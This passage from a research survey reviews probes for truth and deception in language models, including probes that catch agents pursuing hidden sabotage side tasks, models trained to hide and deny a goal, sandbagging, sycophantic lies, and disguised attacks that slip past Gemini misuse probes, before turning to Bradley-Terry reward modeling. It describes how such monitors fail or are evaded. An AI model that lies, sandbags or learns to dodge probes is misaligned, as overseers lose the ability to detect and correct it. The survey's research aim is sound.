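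The consistency term may have contributed little even where CCS worked. In the original experiments, a method that ignored consistency and used the direction in which the pairs' differences varied most was 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS.

Researchers then tried to repair the approach. The research group EleutherAI reported that CCS's results varied greatly across runs, datasets and models, and developed a successor that also used some labels. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) grouped similar activations and normalized each group separately to remove distracting features. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) retested CCS alongside other methods that use no labels, or labels only from an easier task. On math problems, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when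 the prompt mentioned that someone agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods tracked the speaker's political leaning instead.

No method was reliable on all the tests. Canavan and colleagues add that a failure could go unnoticed in real use, because the people who need such a method have no labels to check it with.

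### Truth probes trained with labels

Several features of the training data may fit a probe's labels equally well. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether wording is one of them by comparing published truth probes with classifiers that use only a statement's wording. Most of the probes transfer to new topics much better than the wording classifiers do. But after training on statements that one number is larger than another and testing on statements that one is smaller, the wording classifier got 0 percent right and a probe on Llama-2-13B got 7 percent. In the training data, a statement is true when its first number is the larger one, so a probe that learned this rule instead of truth would be wrong about every "smaller than" statement. On the larger Llama-2-70B, a probe got 55 percent, close to guessing.

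Transfer can also depend on the prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one arithmetic task reached an AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements, while a probe trained on another arithmetic task transferred poorly. The second probe also reached 0.96 when the prompt asked the model to judge whether each statement was true. On harder tasks, where the activations for true and false statements overlap, transfer failed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, reported reasonable transfer with limited supervision.

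A probe may also detect the answer the model is about to give instead of what the model represents as true. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025), linear probes predicted a model's "True" or "False" answer well under every instruction, including an instruction to answer incorrectly. Such a probe can predict the model's answers accurately and still give the wrong label when the model lies. When a model answers honestly and correctly, its answers match the truth, so those examples can't show whether a probe has learned to detect the answer or the truth.

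### General and specific directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the cases where probes generalize with the cases where they fail. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of five types of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgments. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own type and transferred well to the other four.

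The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In sycophantic lies, the model abandoned its original answer to a science question after a user who claimed expertise gave a different one. In "expectation-inverted" lies, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the researchers counted true statements as lies. Counting them this way is debatable, but it doesn't explain the low score, because on these data a probe that tracked literal truth would have scored near 0 and one that tracked whether the model followed the prompt would have scored near 1.

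A probe trained on all the types together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has some truth directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one, and that a probe trained on a single domain picks up a mixture of both. As evidence, they extracted five perpendicular directions that each worked in every domain. After removing shared directions, they still found directions that detected falsehoods in one domain and did little better than chance elsewhere.

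The joint probe is limited evidence for a shared representation of truth. If each domain had its own unrelated direction, the sum of those directions could still detect falsehoods in all of them. Ying and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation, and warn that a probe trained on many domains may still miss new kinds of lie.

They found one measure that almost perfectly accounts for how well a probe transfers (R² = 0.98). For two probes with weights a and b, and test data with covariance matrix Σ, it is

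aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb)).

This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The ordinary cosine accounts for much less of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.56). It also counts directions in which the data hardly vary. For example, if the data have a standard deviation of 10 in one dimension and 0.1 in another, probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) have a cosine of 0.20 but produce almost identical scores. The correlation can't predict transfer to unlabeled data, though, because the second probe has to be trained on labeled examples from the new domain.

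The training that turns a base model into a chat model may have created part of the gap between sycophancy and other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, which had only been trained to predict text. Probes trained on other types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

The general truth direction detected falsehoods most widely, but it steered the model less well than domain-specific directions did. The researchers added truth directions to Llama-3.1-8B's internal calculations and measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer to a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Domain-specific directions raised the log of the probability ratio by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio by about 5 percent. The general direction lowered the log by 0.07. Both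 effects are small, and the test favored directions learned from factual statements, since the general direction also reflected sycophancy. Still, the result fits the previous section's distinction between the direction that best reads a feature and the one that best changes it.

### A perfect score

A small study shows how easily a transfer test can go wrong. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, collected honest answers and lies from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A linear probe trained on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two.

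Every lie in this test came from a prompt that began with an invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. The topic changed between training and testing, but this difference in prompts, the most likely confound, stayed the same. A probe that recognized only the game would also have scored 1.000. Nyoma acknowledges this and recommends training on one format of lie and testing on another. In a separate experiment that changed both the format of the lies and the family of models, the average AUROC was 0.821. Attempts to steer honest runs by adding a direction that detected deception produced no coherent lies in eight tries.

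*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast. Three of its five deception probes scored 1.000 on held-out data of the kind they were trained on, but the best score on two new datasets combined was 0.722. The best score was 0.992 on one of the new datasets, where, as in the training data, honest and deceptive examples contained identical answers and differed only in the instructions before them. The best score was only 0.706 on the other, where the deception was in the answer itself.

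Different types of deception may require different probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance. Choosing the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception improved it by up to 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit because the researchers chose the matches after seeing the results.

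### Detecting sabotage and hidden goals

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organization FAR.AI, provides the best recent evidence that probes transfer to new kinds of data. Its training set contains 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. Half of the transcripts include a statement that contradicts something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. About three quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply. The researchers trained several probes, from linear ones to a small transformer that reads several layers and many words at once.

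Researchers tested these probes on AI agents carrying out long computer tasks. Some agents also had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything it wasn't asked to do, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another. The strongest monitors that read only the agent's visible actions reached 0.977 and 0.976, and cost much more to run. The probes were still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

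Sabotage is very different from short conversations, but the lies have something in common with those in training. Each agent's instructions mentioned the side task, so a denial contradicted text in the agent's context.

A harder test used eight models that had been separately trained to have a hidden goal and to deny it. The transcript alone doesn't show whether such a denial is a lie. On five of the models, the probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at math. Comparing the model's own probabilities for admitting and denying the goal worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

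One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to enterprise customers. When its instructions described the user as an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94 percent of its false denials of this goal, with a 2 percent false alarm rate. When they described the user as being on the free tier, the probe caught only 2 percent. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in its free-tier role the model may not "believe" that it has the goal. *Did you lie?* (2026) similarly questions whether many such test models hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. If they don't, the researchers are wrong to label their denials as lies, and the probe is right not to flag them. But a safety auditor who tested the model as a free-tier user would still have missed the goal.

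A probe with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for false statements by agents had an AUROC of 0.979. At a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, it caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive cases, and at 1 percent it caught only 18.9 percent. If one case in 1,000 were deceptive, a detector performing as the probe did at the 2 percent rate would raise about 35 false alarms for every deceptive case it caught.

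### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built for a commercial product. The probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, so the results concern misuse, not deception. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on several kinds of new data, including prompts of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

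Long prompts reduced the probes' performance the most. The standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a short request has little effect on the average in a long prompt. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request score +10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens the average is 4.5, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is almost exactly −1.

The table gives error rates in percent. The first four columns of numbers show the share of attacks missed, and the last shows the share of long harmless prompts wrongly flagged. In the "disguised" attacks, a language model rewrote the request as part of a story.

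| Classifier | Short | Long | Multi-turn | Disguised | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 | 1.2 |
| Selected probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

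An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but this alone wasn't enough. Training it on long prompts solved the problem, but at 22 times the training cost, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. Scoring a text by its highest-scoring token avoids dilution, but then any one of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a long harmless text can cause a false alarm. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82 percent of the long harmless prompts.

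The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise that takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 3 percent of the long attacks. This repair worked because the researchers knew why probes had been failing on long prompts. They had no comparable explanation for the other shifts, and the probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and more than 40 percent of the disguised ones.

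The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model used as a classifier. Combining the two by sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8 percent of prompts where the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since deployed misuse probes based on this work in Gemini.

Training can make a probe unreliable, as can people rewriting their prompts. If developers train a model against a probe, the model may learn to avoid detection instead of changing its behavior, and the probe may then no longer measure what it was built to measure.

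### Restricting what a probe can read

No training set can include every future kind of lie, so some researchers limit the directions a probe may use, hoping to exclude those that reflect only the training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-playing lies told by Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on reports that concealed insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The ordinary probe scored 0.706 on the insider-trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging.

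The activations contained enough information for higher scores. Probes trained directly on each new dataset scored at least 0.869, even when restricted to the top 100 principal components of the role-playing data. Yoo and Skapars then used labels from the new data to pick 13 or 14 of these components, but still fitted the probe's weights on the role-playing lies. These probes scored 0.929 and 0.832, so the original probe had been relying on the wrong directions.

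Those labels wouldn't be available in practice, so the researchers had a language model read the training examples at both ends of each component, describe the contrast, and rate how likely that contrast was to apply elsewhere. A probe limited to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading, closing 78 percent of the gap to the label-based selection, and 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 25 percent.

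In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had a small Llama model answer questions as a spin doctor, a whistleblower and other deceptive or honest personas, and averaged the activations for each persona. They then trained probes using only each response's position along the three directions in which these averages varied most. These probes transferred better than ordinary probes between most pairs of datasets, especially where the ordinary probes had done badly. They did worse on some pairs where ordinary probes had already done well, including cases where the training and test data came from the same dataset. Some test sets had as few as 22 responses, so the results for individual pairs are uncertain.

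Both studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the failures they fixed may be partly due to the models' small size. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that every type of probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family. The best probe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* scored 0.706 on role-playing lies, where an earlier linear probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 had scored 0.964.

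## Do human choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, and what is learned when they do not?

Sparse autoencoders and probes help researchers interpret a network, but developers also use surrogate objectives to change what a network does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and a language model learns to produce high-scoring answers. The target objective is the quality of an answer as people judge it, for which nobody has a formula.

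The usual surrogate is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also ranks sports teams. It assumes that every answer to a question has a score r, and that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

P(a ≻ b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response has a 50 percent chance of being chosen over one with an equal score, a 73 percent chance if its score is higher by 1, and an 88 percent chance if its score is higher by 2. Direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the same formula.

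### The consistency theorem

Training looks for the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. This is the same as minimizing the average of

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

which is the logistic loss from the first section, with the score gap as the margin.

As in the spam example, the expected loss for a pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. If some set of scores gives the true probability for every pair, those scores minimize the loss on all pairs at once, so minimizing the loss with enough data recovers them up to a constant. The constant is undetermined because predictions depend only on the differences between scores, and adding 5 to every score leaves those differences unchanged. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) notes that fixing the score of one reference answer removes this ambiguity.

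The formula follows from a simple model of judging. A judge perceives each answer's true score plus a random error, and picks the answer with the higher perceived score. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), their differences follow the logistic curve σ. Normally distributed errors give a slightly different curve, which Thurstone proposed in 1927.

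The theorem therefore assumes that a single scale of quality exists, that preferences are transitive, that the link between score gaps and choices is logistic, and that all the judges share the same underlying scores. These assumptions imply that odds multiply, which researchers can test. If 70 percent of people prefer A to B and 70 percent prefer B to C, the odds of preferring A to C must be 7/3 × 7/3, so 84 percent must prefer A to C. Thurstone's curve gives 85 percent, so the choice of link hardly matters in this case.

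If only 60 percent preferred A to C, the majorities would still be transitive, but no scores would fit. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa distinguish three grades of transitivity in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026). The Bradley-Terry model implies the strongest, under which the preference for A over C must be at least as large as the preferences for A over B and for B over C. A figure of 75 percent for A over C would meet that condition but still break the multiplication rule. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) points out more generally that preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive. Finding no cycles in a dataset therefore doesn't establish that the Bradley-Terry model is right.

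Reward modeling also has far less data per answer than the classical theory requires. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts it with a public chatbot ranking that compared 130 language models over 1.7 million times, or more than 26,000 comparisons per model. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least about N log N. The reward model therefore has to learn a general rule that computes the score from the text.

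Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can learn such a rule if it has enough comparisons, the true score is a smooth function of a fixed numerical representation of the text, and training comes close to the lowest possible loss. The result therefore depends on the class and optimization conditions as well as the data condition.

### When choices have scores

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming that scores exist. Let P(a, b) be the share of comparisons for a given question in which a wins and b loses. They prove that Bradley-Terry scores exist exactly when some positive function h satisfies

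P(a, b) / P(b, a) = h(a) / h(b)

for every pair that people compared. The scores are then r = log h.

This factorization condition holds whenever the winning and losing answers are drawn independently, each from its own distribution. An answer's score is then log h, where h is how common the answer is among winners divided by how common it is among losers. For example, suppose 60 percent of winners and 20 percent of losers are short answers, and the rest are long. A short answer has h = 0.6/0.2 = 3 and a long one has h = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so a short answer beats a long one with probability 3/(3 + 0.5), or about 86 percent.

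Developers can create such data by taking winners from a good generator and losers from a bad one. If they instead make each winner by editing the loser, the two are not independent, and Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model may be misspecified. It does not prove misspecification, because their converse theorem shows only that preferences with Bradley-Terry scores could have come from independent winners and losers. For example, if people compare A only with B, and C only with D, the winner reveals the loser, but some set of scores still fits any result.

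For the same reason, ordinary preference data rarely reveal violations of the Bradley-Terry model. When each question has only two answers, the gap between their scores can be set to match any split among the judges, and no cycle can appear, regardless of how the judges would compare those answers with a third. The misspecification matters later, when the reward model has to rank many answers to the same question.

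### The closest Bradley-Terry model

If no scores fit the true choice probabilities exactly, the loss still has a minimum. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the loss equals a constant plus an average of KL divergences, weighted by how often people compared each pair. Each divergence measures how far the predicted choice probabilities for a pair are from the true ones. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model that minimizes this weighted average.

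One test on artificial data used choice probabilities altered so that no scores fitted them exactly but the closest Bradley-Terry model stayed the same. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about as close to that model's scores as with the unaltered data. But the predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered data. More comparisons of the same kind can't remove the part of this error that arises because no Bradley-Terry model fits the altered probabilities.

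The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model can be uninformative. Suppose three judges rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses a similar example to show that a group's preferences can form a cycle even when each judge's preferences are consistent. Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair, although the true split is always 67 to 33.

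The second example has no cycle, but the learned order contradicts the majority. Suppose 60 percent of judges rank the answers A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A, and they compare all pairs equally often. With A's score fixed at 0, the loss is lowest when B scores 0.31 and C scores −1.24, which places B above A even though 60 percent of judges prefer A to B.

| Preference | Share of judges | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
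|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model ranks B first, although 60 percent of the judges prefer A to B and 60 percent prefer A to C. Minimizing the loss makes each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual one. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons, but B wins 70 percent because it beats C every time.

The result also depends on which comparisons the developers collect, even when the judges' opinions stay the same. A would come first if judges compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared each of the other pairs, or if the dataset did not include C.

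Real datasets differ in which comparisons they contain. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. The model trained on UltraFeedback matched the test labels 82 percent of the time, while models trained on two datasets that emphasize safety matched them 74 and 75 percent of the time. The labels came from a separate reward model, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.

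### Hidden differences and the Borda count

The second example is a case of a general theorem from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). The paper studies hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity, the criterion the judge had in mind, or a momentary lapse. It proves that if all pairs are equally common and the scores can take any values, minimizing the loss ranks answers by their average win rate. This is the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks a rival lower.

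The proof uses the condition on win rates from the example. An answer's predicted average win rate rises with its score, and at the minimum it equals the actual rate, so the order of the scores must match the order of the actual win rates. (The full proof adds a small penalty on large scores, so that a minimum always exists.)

Whether the Borda count is a good rule depends on the target objective. In the example, 40 percent of the judges rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so B is a reasonable compromise. But developers who use the Bradley-Terry loss seldom choose the Borda count deliberately, and one of its known weaknesses is that it can reward dishonesty. If the 60 percent who favor A pretended to rank the answers A, C, B, the average win rates would become 60 percent for A, 40 percent for B and 50 percent for C, and A would win.

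The Borda count also does not reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of 20 percent of users and −1 point to each of the other 80 percent. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so a developer who wanted to maximize average benefit would include the information. But 80 percent of the comparisons go against including it, so the Borda count favors leaving it out.

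The learned order matches the order of average benefit if the hidden context acts like noise that is independent and identically distributed across answers. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can recover the order of average benefit in every case from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

They also measured one form of hidden context in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Judges chose the more helpful answer in one half of the data and the less harmful answer in the other. The researchers trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer, and calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from differences between answers. The share was 89 percent for the helpfulness half and 77 percent for the harmlessness half, but only 53 percent for the two combined.

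Mixing the criteria made the reward model less safe. The researchers paired a harmful answer with a safe one for prompts designed to trick a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher 4 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for one trained on the combined data. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range, which penalizes answers that rate differently on the two criteria, reduced this to 13 percent in the better of two versions. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model trained on the combined data.

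### Disagreement in real preference data

HH-RLHF mixes two sets of instructions, but judges also disagree when their instructions are the same. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several judges compared each pair of answers. It counted a pair as divided if judges preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference.

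| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Judges per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Divided pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Agreement (weighted kappa) | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and found that most of the disagreements reflected taste or an ambiguous request. Length contributed to 38 percent of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44 percent in the HelpSteer2 sample. Factual errors and similar faults contributed to 14 and 24 percent, respectively.

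People's choices can fit the Bradley-Terry model even when they disagree. The model represents a 60–40 split as a score gap of 0.41, whether 40 percent of people have a different taste or everyone has the same taste and errs 40 percent of the time. Which explanation is true matters when the model combines several pairs, as in the example with A, B and C.

A reward model should at least predict a smaller gap when judges are divided. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models trained on these datasets predicted similar gaps whether judges were divided or agreed. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading reward model at the time, gave its preferred answer an average win probability of 84 percent when the judges agreed on a winner and 76 percent even when most judges called the pair a tie.

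Part of the problem comes from the labels. Developers often replace several votes with the majority choice, so a 3–1 split is treated in the loss as a certain win. When Zhang and colleagues trained on every vote in MultiPref instead, the models' average win probability fell from 66 to 58 percent on ties, but also from 79 to 67 percent on pairs where annotators agreed. The models still failed to distinguish divided pairs from the others. Reward models that output a distribution of scores did this better, with an AUROC 0.16 higher.

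### Calibration and cycles

A model is calibrated if the events it gives a probability of 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time. (This differs from the classification calibration of a loss in the first section.) Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) test the single scale fairly directly in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. They trained a separate classifier for every pair of items in two real datasets of rankings, *movies* and *political*, and the classifiers' probabilities were well calibrated. When they converted these probabilities into one set of scores, calibration became poor. Models that learned scores directly were also generally poorly calibrated. This suggests that restricting the models to one scale caused much of the error, although these datasets don't contain chatbot answers.

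The same researchers examined reward models on RewardBench 2, a test in which the model must pick the best of four answers. Better-calibrated models were usually more accurate, but the calibration and accuracy rankings didn't match perfectly. They matched most closely on safety and staying on topic, and least closely on mathematics and following precise instructions. The benchmark has designated correct answers, so it doesn't show whether a reward model's probabilities match the share of people who prefer each answer.

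Evidence about cycles is weaker, and much of it comes from language models acting as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles among three long answers to the same question at rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time.

These rates are compatible with the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns probabilities to choices and so allows some inconsistency. Suppose a judge follows the model exactly, choosing A over B 70 percent of the time, B over C 70 percent, and A over C 84 percent. If the choices are independent, this judge produces a cycle 15 percent of the time. To refute the model, researchers have to estimate the probability for each pair from repeated choices and show that the odds of choosing A over C differ from the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over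 C.

Mixtures of consistent rankings are a likely source of real cycles. Okahara and colleagues cite this explanation from earlier work, along with studies that found intransitive choices in people. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) asked open-weight language models to choose between every pair in sets of items such as 50 jokes, and found that several orderings predicted the choices better than one. Combining rankings from different metrics can also produce cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) combined metrics such as accuracy and running time, and found at least one cycle among language models in 51 of a benchmark's 57 subjects. That search covered many combinations of models and metrics, so finding one cycle in a subject is weak evidence that cycles are common there.

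*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward function can reproduce every majority preference if and only if those preferences are transitive. A cycle violates transitivity, and if judges' rankings are random, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. Real judges agree on a great deal, such as that a correct answer is better than gibberish, so cycles are less likely in ordinary sets of answers than this result suggests. The result is more relevant to answers of similar quality that differ in length or style, where Zhang and colleagues found a lot of disagreement.

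### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues defend the Bradley-Terry model by arguing that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly to pick the best one, even if its probabilities are wrong. Any increasing transformation of the true score preserves the correct ranking, a property they call order consistency.

The defense works if one true scale of quality exists and only the link function is wrong. Suppose people choose the better of two answers more than half the time, by a margin that grows with the difference in quality. Then they also choose the better answer over any third answer more often than they choose the worse one over it, so the better answer has the higher Borda count. If all pairs are equally common, minimizing the loss ranks the answers correctly whatever the shape of the link function.

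The model can also recover the correct order under some other violations. In the earlier example, 70 percent preferred A to B, 70 percent preferred B to C, and only 60 percent preferred A to C. The best fit predicts about 60, 60 and 70 percent, respectively. The order is right, although each probability is off by about 10 points.

Sun and colleagues' formal guarantee for order consistency is less useful, because it requires the reward model to agree with more than 85 percent of the judges' choices. In the paper's numerical examples, judges identify the better answer between 67 and 84 percent of the time, so even a perfect reward model would agree with them too rarely to meet the requirement.

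Differences between judges are a more serious objection, because the defense only works if there is one true order. In the example with 60 and 40 percent, the majority's order is A, B, C, but minimizing the loss gives B, A, C. In the three-way cycle, the majority has no order. Sun and colleagues propose a simpler alternative to Bradley-Terry training, a classifier that predicts whether an answer won its comparison without seeing the opponent. Their classifier doesn't solve the problem, because when all pairs are equally common, the probability of beating an unknown opponent is the Borda count.

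Ranking answers correctly is also not enough for the way developers usually train language models. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a list depends only on the order of the scores, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between them, so two reward models that rank answers the same way can produce different policies. For example, if the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and the penalty has a weight of 1, a score gap of 1 leads to a probability of 73 percent for the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 leads to 88 percent.

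### General preference models and Nash learning

A model can avoid the single scale by predicting the preference between two answers directly. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) trains a general preference model, which can represent cycles because it gives each answer a vector instead of a single score. The researchers tested it on UltraFeedback answers rated for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. They created cycles by switching the criterion from one comparison to the next, which produced four test sets of 216 to 363 cases. The results show that the model can learn cycles, but not that cycles are common in real preferences.

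A model needs enough dimensions to represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built similar data in which one answer beats three others that form a cycle. Models first learned that one answer dominates, which raised accuracy from 50 to 75 percent, and then learned the cycle, but a general preference model with two-dimensional vectors failed to learn the cycle. A Bradley-Terry model would also remain at about 75 percent, because its best fit gives the three cyclic answers equal scores.

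Another option is to score each answer separately, but with a distribution instead of a single number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a probability for each of several ratings. The predicted probability that people prefer one answer to another is the probability that its randomly drawn rating is higher. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9 to 7.4 percent over earlier reward models on standard benchmarks. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the ratings follow Gumbel distributions of the same shape. Without that restriction, preferences can form cycles. If A's rating is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's 1, 6 or 8, and C's 3, 5 or 7, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

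Without a single score, developers need a new definition of the best policy. Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies. As Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, the goal is a policy whose answers people prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. For the three-way cycle, this policy gives each answer one third of the time, like the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors. In the example with 60 and 40 percent, it always gives A, because A beats both alternatives.

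This approach takes more computation than maximizing a score. A model that takes two answers as input needs 120 comparisons to cover every pair among 16 answers, while a reward model needs only 16 scores. Models that compute one vector per answer avoid most of this extra computation. Training also has to sample answers from two policies and compare them, and the best response changes whenever the opponent does, so simple updates can cycle without converging. Raheja and Pochhi describe a method called EGPO whose final policy converges to the solution. The preference model is itself a learned surrogate, so it can still fail on answers unlike those in its training data.

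Nash learning also replaces one voting rule with another. It always chooses A, which is the last choice of 40 percent of people. In the Pell Grant example, it would leave out the information, as the Bradley-Terry model does, because 80 percent of users prefer an answer without it.

Developers who want to preserve disagreement can train several reward models instead. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for an ensemble in which the share of reward models preferring an answer matches the share of people who do. Two reward models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would reproduce the second example exactly. The researchers prove that an ensemble with a mean squared error of at most ε needs only about 1/ε members. But finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single question with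 known percentages. Each member also needs its own policy, and developers still have to decide which policy answers a given user.

Even a perfect ensemble may not describe the real groups of judges. If half the judges rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. B is nobody's first choice in the first population, and A is nobody's first choice in the second, but anonymous pairwise comparisons can't distinguish the two populations. Raheja and Pochhi report that identifying the groups requires rankings of at least three answers.

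Rankings still don't show how much each person cares, but ratings can. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting scores to each person's utility by least squares recovers the average benefit, which comparisons can miss. This works with real ratings only if 10 points from one person mean the same as 10 points from another.

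## Does a KL penalty limit the harm done by a wrong reward?

Developers know that reward models make mistakes, so they seldom let a language model maximize the learned score alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is usually the same model before reinforcement learning. For each question, training maximizes

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is an answer from the policy π, β is the strength of the penalty, and r is the proxy reward, the learned score that stands in for an answer's true value.

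### The best policy under the penalty

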